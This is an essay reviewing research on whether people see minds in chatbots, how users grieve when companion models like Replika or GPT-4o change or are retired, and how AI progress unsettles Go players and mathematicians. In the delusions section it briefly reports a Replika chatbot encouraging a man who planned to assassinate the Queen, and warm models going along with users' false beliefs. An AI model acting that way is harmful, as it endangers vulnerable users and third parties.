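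A chatbot that merely knows a lot may not seem conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a 2026 paper, describes an earlier survey in which people judged consciousness from samples of LLM dialogue. Signs of self-reflection and emotion influenced their judgments more than apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, also from 2026, gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that makes a chatbot seem more conscious. Developers have good reasons to want a chatbot to admit uncertainty, but this may also make it seem more self-aware.

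In the dialogue survey, the same cue raised some people's ratings and lowered those of others. Perhaps one reader takes "I find this sad" as a sign of feeling, while another thinks somebody has trained the program to sound sad.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether describing LLMs differently changes how much mind people ascribe to them. In November 2024 they recruited American adults with no special knowledge of AI or computer science, and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. The researchers based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

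Apart from this, the researchers made the videos as similar as they could. Each lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how LLMs learn from data. Afterwards, everyone rated the 40 capacities and answered five more questions, including how much they trusted what LLMs produce.

The table compares people who watched the companion video with everyone else. All the ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

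| Rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. It mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers must have inferred more than the narrator told them. The emotional rating was still only 2.15, close to the bottom of the scale, so the video made people less certain that LLMs lack feelings without convincing many that LLMs have them.

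People who watched the machine or tool videos rated LLMs' mental capacities no lower than people who watched nothing. Ratings of emotional capacities had almost no room to fall, but ratings of LLMs' ability to know things and reason about them could easily have fallen and didn't. Weizenbaum's maxim that to explain is to explain away does not seem to hold for a five-minute explanation of an LLM.

The tool and machine videos did make people more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted. People who watched the tool video also trusted LLM output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), and people who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than those who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48). People can therefore feel more positive about LLMs after hearing them described as machines, without seeing any more of a mind in them.

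The difference in trust fits an experiment that Colombatto and colleagues ran with their 410 participants. For each of 40 questions, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right only 62 per cent of the time. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed the advice more often. Those who rated it as more conscious followed it slightly less, if anything (a correlation of −0.10), although they were more likely to say they trusted ChatGPT in general (0.25). Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may like it more, but has no particular reason to think it knows the populations of countries.

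### The follow-up with 604 people

People who have just watched a video calling LLMs companions may guess what the researchers hope to hear and adjust their ratings accordingly. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether the videos also affected behaviour, using the same videos with 604 new participants. This time people also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they read an answer from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it completely.

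The companion video again raised ascription nine months after the original experiment, so the effect doesn't seem to be due to chance. But it made almost no difference to how much people relied on Theta. Participants agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen, and at least as often when it was wrong. They did notice contradictions, which reduced agreement from 85 to 62 per cent overall and from 87 to 57 per cent among those who had watched the machine video. A mechanical description may therefore make people more alert to contradictions, even though it doesn't change what kind of mind they think an LLM has.

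Stone's survey included a weaker version of the same test, in which people read a news story describing LLMs in either human or computational terms. The wording didn't affect how much mind they ascribed to LLMs. A metaphor in a news story is much easier to overlook than a five-minute video about AI companionship, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that the occasional "thinks" or "understands" in a newspaper does less harm than critics fear. Repeated messages over several years might have a larger effect, but neither study can show this.

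### Does a short conversation make a chatbot seem more minded?

People also form impressions from the chatbot itself. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with systems including ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. Participants either read short examples of a chatbot's replies or talked to one themselves, and rated how much agency and experience it had. Even a brief encounter raised ratings of agency, and in some cases of experience. People who had used chatbots more, or who were more inclined to see human qualities in things generally, ascribed more mind to them.

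Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than talking to the chatbot. QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), one researcher's article about the experiments, suggests this is because many participants used the chatbot like a search engine, asking it plain factual questions. The examples showed humour and creativity, which those participants never asked for. If this is right, people who use a chatbot only as a tool may see less of a mind in it partly because they see less of its humour and creativity.

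People may rate a chatbot's mental abilities higher after using it because they have learned something about it. If a man who thinks of chatbots as little more than telephone menus watches one plan a week of meals around his daughter's nut allergy, he has good reason to raise his estimate of its ability to plan. But fluent language can also raise ratings through the ELIZA effect, so researchers can't tell from a rise alone which of the two caused it.

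The rise in ascribed agency is easier to defend as learning than the rise in ascribed experience, because a witty poem is good evidence that a program can write with wit but little evidence that it can feel pain. The advantage of the selected examples is ambiguous. They showed people a wider range of what LLMs can do, but they also showed the chatbot at its best, so readers who took them as typical would have overestimated it.

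Showing people failures as well as successes would help, because someone who is learning should lower their rating after seeing bad answers. Chen and colleagues' follow-up comes close to this, since some participants rated LLMs before reading Theta's unreliable answers and others rated them afterwards. Among participants who had watched the companion video, those who rated afterwards gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 against 5.83), and the gap was similar among those who had watched the tool video. Emotional ratings hardly differed. This looks like learning, because a muddled answer about scuba diving should reduce confidence in a program's reasoning but has no bearing on whether it feels anything. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference was not statistically significant across all participants combined.

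Colombatto and colleagues' data show a weak sign of illusion. Participants who took the population quiz before rating ChatGPT rated its consciousness 24 out of 100 on average, compared with 19 for those who rated it first. The names of 40 countries are not evidence that ChatGPT is conscious, especially since other people had chosen them. But the difference barely reached significance on one test, and a Bayesian analysis found no good evidence that it was real. Researchers could test for illusion more directly by letting people talk to ELIZA, whose rules anyone can read, and checking whether their ratings of its understanding rise.

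Some people who give these ratings may not believe the chatbot has a mind. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 paper, cites a review that found people consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. People did this most reliably when the system used language and responded to their actions. Someone who gives a chatbot 5 out of 7 for "knowing things" may mean only that it is useful to talk as if it knows things.

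The rise seen in the laboratory doesn't seem to build up over the years. The Sentience Institute's surveys show no steep rise in belief in sentient AI in the United States between 2021 and 2026, though chatbots went from a curiosity to a daily habit for many people in that time. A steep rise would be expected if each encounter left people slightly more convinced. Chen and colleagues found that cognitive ratings fell between their two experiments, from 5.58 to 5.22, while emotional ratings stayed about the same. People may be impressed when they first see what an LLM can do, and less so once they have caught it making things up. That would fit Heyselaar's idea that people respond socially to computers while the technology is new.

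### Does affection come from seeing a mind, or the reverse?

People who see more of a mind in a chatbot also tend to have stronger feelings towards it. Someone may grow fond of a chatbot because they think it understands them, or the fondness may come first and lead to that belief. Something else, such as a lifelong tendency to treat nonhuman things like people, could also produce both.

*Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular users of the companion chatbot Replika and 135 non-users. The users rated how far the relationship had helped or harmed their social interactions, their relationships with family and friends, and their self-esteem. Those who saw their Replika as more conscious reported more benefit (a correlation of 0.44), as did those who saw it as more humanlike (0.52). Users ascribed much more experience to the chatbot than non-users did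 (3.60 against 1.96 out of 7), but no more agency. This suggests that companion users differ from non-users in believing that the chatbot can feel, rather than in believing that it is clever.

The researchers suggest that people who readily see a chatbot as similar to themselves may get more out of its company, or that people with unmet social needs may see it as human because they need human contact. A single survey can't establish which explanation is right, and this one measured the benefits people reported, not their affection for the chatbot.

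The non-users, however, had only read a description of Replika and imagined having a relationship with it, so affection for a particular chatbot could not have influenced how they saw it. Yet those who thought Replika more humanlike also expected to benefit more from it, and the correlation (0.50) was almost the same as among users. The correlation for consciousness was lower (0.28), though with samples of this size the gap could easily be due to chance. Much of the link among users may therefore come from something both groups share, such as a general liking for AI or the reasonable assumption that a humanlike companion would be better company.

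An experiment can settle the order of events by changing what people believe before they meet the chatbot. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum. Half read that a Replika chatbot named Jackie thinks, reflects and has a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that Jackie computes answers from a database without any mind or emotion. Everyone then talked to Jackie for 15 minutes.

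The participants then judged Jackie as a potential companion. They rated whether they could feel in step with Jackie, as people do when they enjoy spending time together, and whether Jackie could inspire them or make them better people. Those who had read about a mind gave higher ratings for feeling in step, but not for inspiration. Most people in both groups doubted that Jackie would make much of a companion.

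Banks and Li conclude that leading people to think a machine has a mind helps them see it as a companion, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. Their checks didn't clearly show that the two descriptions had changed what people believed about Jackie's mind. The description of Jackie as having a mind also mentioned "a warm personality" and meaningful social connections, while the other mentioned only simulated social functions. People who read the first may have expected good company simply because of that wording.

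The participants had also answered questions about AI in general before they read anything about Jackie. Those who already thought AI could feel were more likely to say they could be in step with Jackie, and those who thought AI could plan and judge were more likely to say it could inspire them. They reported these beliefs first, so it is unlikely that 15 minutes with Jackie produced them. But something else could have caused both the beliefs and the later judgments, and Banks and Li say the direction of their statistical model is not a causal claim.

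The three-week Replika trial offers some evidence for the opposite direction, from fondness to seeing a mind. People who wanted company at the start of the trial later found the chatbot more human. But wanting company in general is not the same as being fond of a particular chatbot. None of these studies made some people fonder of a chatbot than others and then tested whether the fonder group saw more of a mind in it.

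Seeing a mind in a chatbot and being attached to it probably influence each other, though either can occur without the other. A lonely man who hopes that someone is listening may read a sympathetic reply as a sign of feeling, and become more attached as a result.

Researchers could test whether people usually grow fond of a chatbot before or after they come to think it can feel. They could randomly give people a warm or a cool version of the same chatbot for several months, and ask them every week how fond of it they were and how much they thought it could feel. If fondness rose some weeks before belief in the chatbot's feelings did, that would be decent evidence that fondness usually comes first.

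### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness persuaded him. Google and most scientists rejected the claim. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes it as one of the first notable cases of someone with expertise in the field making such a claim. Until then, people could easily put such beliefs down to a lack of understanding.

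Lemoine's case is less strange than it may appear. An engineer may know that an LLM produces sentences by predicting the next piece of text, but he would need a theory of consciousness to judge whether such a system could feel anything, and engineering training doesn't provide one. When he relies on his impression of the conversation instead, he is in much the same position as any other user.

Most specialists do not share Lemoine's view. In 2025 Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who worked in AI, in universities or industry, and 212 members of the public. Both groups mostly rejected the idea that AI can think or be conscious. The researchers recruited participants partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the exact percentages may not apply more widely. One engineer's belief shows that technical knowledge does not always prevent people from seeing a mind in a chatbot, but a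 single case can't show how much such knowledge usually helps.

Technical knowledge is also different from familiarity. Frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT, but many of them may have known nothing about how language models are trained. Frequent use might encourage the belief, or people already inclined to see ChatGPT as conscious might use it more.

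### Chatbots and delusions

Believing that a chatbot is conscious is not in itself a delusion, which psychiatrists generally define as a belief held with great conviction despite clear evidence against it. As Fortune (2026) notes, most AI researchers dispute that chatbots are sentient, but the question remains open enough that a person can hold the minority view and be mentally well. Someone who becomes certain that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission, and stops sleeping to carry it out, needs help whether or not chatbots are conscious.

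*Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a 2026 paper, accepts that some people who treat chatbots as having minds are only pretending, but argues that extreme acts by people who had become closely attached to a chatbot suggest that many users are sincere. These acts are good evidence that the people who committed them were sincere, but they don't show much about the far larger number of users who are fond of a chatbot and do nothing extreme.

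Guingrich and Graziano describe a man who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. His Replika chatbot encouraged him, and he took significant steps towards doing it. But he had wanted to kill her before his relationship with it began, and nobody can be sure whether he would have gone as far without the chatbot.

A chatbot could make a delusion worse even if the user never thinks of it as a mind. A woman who believes that her neighbours are poisoning her could treat the chatbot purely as a source of information and still become more certain each time it agrees with her. Models trained to be warm are a particular danger here because they tend to go along with false beliefs. Since she already knows she is talking to a machine, reducing that tendency might protect her more than reminding her that it is one.

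News reports can't show how often any of this happens, because journalists have no reason to write about the people who came to no harm. They also usually can't show whether the chatbot started the delusion or the person turned to it because they were already becoming ill. Doctors could learn more by asking patients with a first episode of psychosis when their chatbot use and their symptoms began, and by comparing their chatbot use with that of similar people who are well.

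## How do users react when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn?

When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, many people can lose a companion on the same day. This gives researchers something close to an experiment on attachment, which they could hardly run themselves. We would expect people who use the chatbot as a tool to complain about whatever it no longer does well and switch to another. Those who are attached to it would more likely mourn it and resist a replacement, even one that performs better.

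There is a large public record of how users reacted to three changes. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, but brought GPT-4o back within days after users protested. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Some users mourned each change, but mourning and refusing to switch are less reliable signs of attachment than they seem.

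### Replika and erotic role-play

Luka updated Replika after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, but the update also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. Some of them took it as a romantic rejection, according to Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half of Replika's users had designated it a romantic partner, so many people could have felt this way.

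Boles describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on how users reacted to this update and to the release of GPT-5. He and his colleagues collected 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

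| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about an attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common in both communities. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

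The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points among Replika users and 13 among ChatGPT users after the updates. The larger rise among Replika users could reflect stronger attachment to a chatbot sold for intimacy. It could also reflect how the updates differed, since Luka abruptly removed a feature, while OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance and presented it as an improvement.

The rise in the share of negative posts doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Suppose 100 people each post once before an update, 20 of them negatively. If those 100 post the same way afterwards and 20 others post only to complain, 40 of the 120 posts are now negative. That share, 33 per cent, is the figure De Freitas found for ChatGPT.

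The posts that mentioned mental health used terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope". These terms are worrying, but De Freitas notes that they are not clinical assessments. A user might mention depression because the chatbot had helped with it, not because the update caused it.

Replika's update removed erotic role-play and changed the chatbot's personality at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change users were reacting to. Someone who paid for erotic role-play and lost it has an ordinary consumer complaint, whether or not they loved the chatbot. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey taken shortly after the update, in which users who felt that their chatbot's identity had changed were more likely to mourn and had worse mental health. This suggests that they were reacting to more than a missing feature, though people who are already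 grieving may also be more likely to say that their companion has changed. Researchers could learn more from users who had never tried erotic role-play but still found that their Replika had turned cold.

### The week GPT-4o disappeared

OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as part of the demonstration at the launch of GPT-5. Within days, some users were writing sincere eulogies for GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found relational attachment, such as describing GPT-4o as a friend or companion, in about 27 per cent of them. About 13 per cent expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built work or routines around the model. These figures include the 6 per cent that expressed both.

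Attachment was twice as common as dependency, though about two-thirds of the posts expressed neither. Nearly half of the posts that expressed dependency also expressed attachment. The two could be hard to tell apart, as when one person described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business" and called its sudden removal a huge blow to that business.

Other users more clearly treat the chatbot as either a companion or a tool. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments on the switch from GPT-4o, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the loss of a "friend of my heart". An English-speaking user responded as one would expect of someone using a tool, commenting that the new version's performance was uneven, sometimes better than the old one's and sometimes behind that of competitors.

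Many users resisted GPT-4o's replacement, which OpenAI called its most advanced model. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. This doesn't necessarily show attachment to GPT-4o in particular, because a smarter but colder model is a worse product for someone who uses a chatbot for comfort.

A person attached to one particular companion should be dissatisfied with even an equally kind substitute, whereas any warm model should satisfy someone who only wants warmth. Lai quotes a user who had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is much better evidence of attachment than a complaint that GPT-5 is unfriendly.

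Researchers disagree about how much warmth users lost. Boles writes that the update reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether the newer models had lost empathy, as #keep4o users said, and concluded that they had not. Both could be right, since a reply can recognise someone's distress without endearments or automatic agreement. If so, some users may have missed a familiar manner, including, for some of them, the flattery.

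Lai also found anger at having no choice, which neither side of the prediction covered. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to contain a protest based on users' rights (27.7 against 14.9 per cent), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", made claims about rights, but that is too few posts to rely on.

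Users can feel this anger without being attached to the chatbot. A carpenter would also be furious if his supplier took back his favourite plane and gave him a newer one, especially if he was paying a monthly fee for it.

### The final retirement

GPT-4o's return did not restore everything that attached users had lost. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. Someone using GPT-4o to edit a contract would rarely have noticed this, but someone telling it about a bereavement might have found herself talking to a different model.

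OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, exceeding its August 2025 peak. Two weeks' notice evidently didn't prevent the protest, although by then users were also organised and had already won once.

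Wu used an LLM, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, about 40 per cent gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The table shows the share of those posts that gave each main reason. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
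| Trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| GPT-4o's manner and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

Users cited relationships more often than any other reason, but in fewer than half of the posts that gave a reason. They did so in about 15 per cent of all the posts Wu could classify. News stories described grieving users accurately, but the campaign was also a dispute over product quality and who gets to decide when a model is withdrawn.

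The smallest category, posts that valued GPT-4o for personalised help or a history of working together, comes closest to tool use. Of these posts, 63 per cent also gave trust or the relationship as a reason. This fits the accounts of people who began with practical tasks and later grew attached, though a campaign to save a chatbot attracts such people.

### Mourning and switching

Only 2.3 per cent of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives and how to switch to them, and Lai also found few accounts of users moving elsewhere. This appears to support the idea that attached users refuse substitutes.

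People who had happily moved to GPT-5 or Claude had little reason to post under a hashtag demanding that OpenAI keep GPT-4o. To find out how many people who used GPT-4o as a tool switched to another model, researchers would need usage records from before and after the change that include people who never complained.

Attached users sometimes switch to another service. Lai describes a study by Jaime Banks of how users reacted when the companion app Soulmate shut down. Some users who thought their companion could move between services tried to "reincarnate" it on another one. Others thought it existed only in that app, and grieved for it as they would for someone who had died. Whether people look for a substitute may therefore depend on whether they think the companion can exist outside the app, as well as on how much they love it.

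People who use a chatbot as a plain tool can also have good reasons to want to keep an old model. Some people in Lai's study had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building procedures around its output. They would have to redo much of that work with a new model, even a better one. An accountant may fight to keep an old spreadsheet program for the same reason.

People may use the language of death even when they haven't lost a companion, as Turkle's interviewee did about her electronic organiser. The content of their grief is more informative. One #keep4o user wrote that they never got to say goodbye to a chatbot called Hugh, a regret that nobody expresses about an organiser.

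Some #keep4o users accused OpenAI of cruelty. This is a difficulty for the make-believe account of chatbot relationships, which compares them to an absorbing novel. Readers can be sad when a novel ends, but they seldom accuse the publisher of cruelty. Fiction can provoke anger too, though, and viewers have campaigned angrily against the cancellation of a television series they knew wasn't real.

### What psychologists mean by attachment

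In everyday English, being attached to something means being fond of it and not wanting to lose it. Many #keep4o users were plainly attached to GPT-4o in this sense. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, following a theory that began with young children and their caregivers. In that theory, an attachment figure serves four functions:

- **Proximity:** the person wants to stay close to the figure.
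- **Safe haven:** the person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed.
- **Secure base:** the figure's support gives the person the confidence to explore.
- **Separation distress:** the person is upset when parted from the figure.

A toddler in a park shows all four. She keeps her father in sight, runs to him when a dog barks, feels safe enough to wander off to the sandpit because he is nearby, and cries if he leaves. She may like the other children a lot without being attached to them in this sense.

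A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applied this stricter meaning to research on robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the reviewers examined 12 original studies and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

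One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is related to having a safe haven, but these figures don't show that the students turned to Replika when something went wrong, explored more confidently because of it, or would have been distressed without it.

A study of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users, summarised in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, found that people described the chatbot as both a safe haven and a secure base. Its main finding, however, was that users felt Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had to look after. *Human-AI attachment* notes that an attachment figure, strictly defined, gives support without needing any in return. Parents support toddlers in this way, but adult partners look after each other, so the finding may show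 a different kind of attachment rather than a lack of it.

Questionnaires with "attachment" in the title don't necessarily measure the four functions either. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that researchers developed with 1,259 participants. The scale measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for the AI. Someone could score highly on all three without using the chatbot as a secure base.

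The review team had lost the detailed records of its original database search, so it checked every source again, dropping two and adding one. It describes the resulting set as non-exhaustive. The review also stopped at 2025, too early to include the studies by Lai and Wu, which contain some of the best evidence of separation distress.

That evidence covers only one of the four functions well. Many posts also describe GPT-4o as a safe haven, but people wrote them after losing it, when they had good reason to emphasise what it had done for them. Nobody has yet shown that chatbots serve as full attachment figures, though they might. To find out, researchers could measure all four functions in a random sample of users when a company announces a model's retirement date, then ask the same people how they are a month after the model has gone.

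### Missing a chatbot and being addicted to one

Being upset when a company withdraws a model does not mean that a user was addicted to it. Dolan explains that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. Use becomes a problem when someone loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite conflict and harm.

Researchers often conflate attachment to AI with addiction to it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, describes work that defines addiction to generative AI partly as excessive attachment to it. The review also reports that some users feel a sense of "incompleteness" when they can't reach an AI system, which some researchers interpret as an emotional bond. But many people feel incomplete without their phone or glasses, so the feeling may not indicate such a bond. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*,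 Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful category.

The editorial on irreplaceable AI suggests looking at how well people adapt. It hypothesizes that some people depend so rigidly on one particular relationship continuing that disrupting it causes lasting distress or interferes with daily life. It presents this as a proposal to test, not an established syndrome. On this view, crying for a week after a chatbot is retired could be an ordinary response to loss, while being unable to work six months later would be a reason for concern.

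The available evidence mostly covers the first few weeks. Negative posts about Replika stayed above their earlier level for close to a month, but such posts can decline because people recover, because they leave the forum, or because others tire of the subject. De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to AI a problem in itself, and thinks it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. But he sees a risk that it exposes them to emotional harm from a company's decisions.

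### How many people mourned?

The #keep4o movement was prominent, but it may have been small. The 1,482 posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts, and the 61,846 Wu collected came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The posts in Wu's collection had about 58 million views, but some of the people who viewed them may not have supported the campaign.

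De Freitas acknowledges a similar problem with Reddit, whose users choose to take part and are more likely to use the apps heavily. He expects them to react more strongly than the average person. But he suspects that the way companies design the apps also contributes to these reactions, in which case ordinary users would be affected too.

Most people who miss a chatbot probably never post about it. In the Elon University poll, about 6 per cent of American adults online said they would miss AI a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. That is millions of people, whereas only a few thousand accounts worldwide used the hashtag. The comparison is rough, because losing one model is a smaller loss than losing all AI, and people are often poor at predicting how they will feel. But it suggests that posts under the hashtag express stronger feelings than a typical user has, and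 come from only a small share of the people who would be sorry to lose a chatbot.

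## Can people who see AI as a tool still be shaken by it?

Whereas the #keep4o users grieved because a company had taken a chatbot away, some mathematicians grieved in October 2026 because AI had become so good at mathematics. After OpenAI released hundreds of new results that month, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said he had cried and woken his daughter. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research."

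Duminil-Copin was upset about what had been done to his field, not about losing a companion, and he could feel the same whether or not the models understand anything. People can have strong feelings about the technology without being fond of a system or believing it has a mind. Some people with these feelings use AI every day to search the literature.

### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, lost four games to one to AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the number one player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

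Lee may have been disturbed partly because there was no one playing against him. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he says the program played so well that it created a sense of alienation. A wall returns every ball without wanting to win, so the comparison suggests that Lee didn't see AlphaGo as a being, though his word "entity" might suggest he did.

Lee had thought of Go as an art form that expressed a player's personality and style. According to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* quotes him as saying that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". The Korean journalist 연 (2026) writes in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* that AI had changed what it meant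 to be a Go professional, and that this was a major factor in Lee's decision to retire.

AI may not have been Lee's only reason for retiring. He retired more than three years after the match, and he had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's professional Go association. Most other professionals kept playing, though they also knew they couldn't beat the best programs. Lee's brother told the interviewer that they were studying the algorithms and trying to close the gap. Perhaps the loss affected Lee more because he had been at the top, while lower-ranked players were already used to facing opponents who were too strong for them.

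Lee's outlook has since changed. In April 2026 he appeared on stage with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and said he had realised how narrow his perspective had been (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sedol*, 2026). In July he told a business forum that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative (Jo, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, 2026).

In experiments reported in *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. The participants may have been consoling themselves or sensibly revising their views. For example, someone who thought skill at board games made humans special has good reason to look for something else after AlphaGo.

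### Hofstadter's fear

Douglas Hofstadter had warned for decades against the ELIZA effect. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said the newer systems frightened and depressed him. He had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but that had seemed too distant to worry about. Now he feared humanity would soon be "left in the dust", and he thought about it practically every day.

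Douglas Hofstadter expressed an earlier form of this fear in 2014, when he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified. His former student Melanie Mitchell describes the meeting in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Hofstadter was disturbed mainly by the possibility that intelligence and creativity might turn out to be easy to produce, and less by the danger machines might pose. He had seen a program's imitation of Chopin fool trained musicians, although he did not think the program understood music.

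By 2023 Hofstadter was willing to consider that LLMs did something like thinking, so he isn't a clear example of someone who sees them only as tools. His earlier reaction to the Chopin program is a better example, because his fear depended on the program being shallow. An imitation by a composer with a rich inner life would have been no insult to Chopin. The shallower the program was, the more its success seemed to diminish what human composers do.

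### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Anecdotes about famous people can't show how common such feelings are. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), three MIT doctoral students, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. According to *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群* by 严肃的人口学八卦 (2026), the survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and about 85 per cent of respondents were graduate students.

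*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports how the answers divided. The others in each row answered neutrally.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenured (permanent) job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
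| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first two rows are forecasts, which people can make without much emotion. A student who reads that universities are cutting posts may calmly conclude that she is less likely to get one. The last two rows are closer to feelings. Another question asked how people would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, and 86 said "very unhappy" while six said "very happy".

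Many of these people used AI as a tool. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that among those who described their use, 85 per cent searched the literature with it, 68 per cent looked for mathematical errors and 54 per cent had it prove specific results. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of those who used AI for research paid for a subscription themselves, and that about 17 per cent of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT. People who dislike using AI but pay for it to keep up with their colleagues are hardly attached to it.

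Their answers also suggest what they were afraid of losing. Asked why they chose mathematics, they most often said they wanted to understand a field deeply or to create and appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", working out why a machine's proof is true and explaining it to others. More than half the respondents said they would rather leave than do only that.

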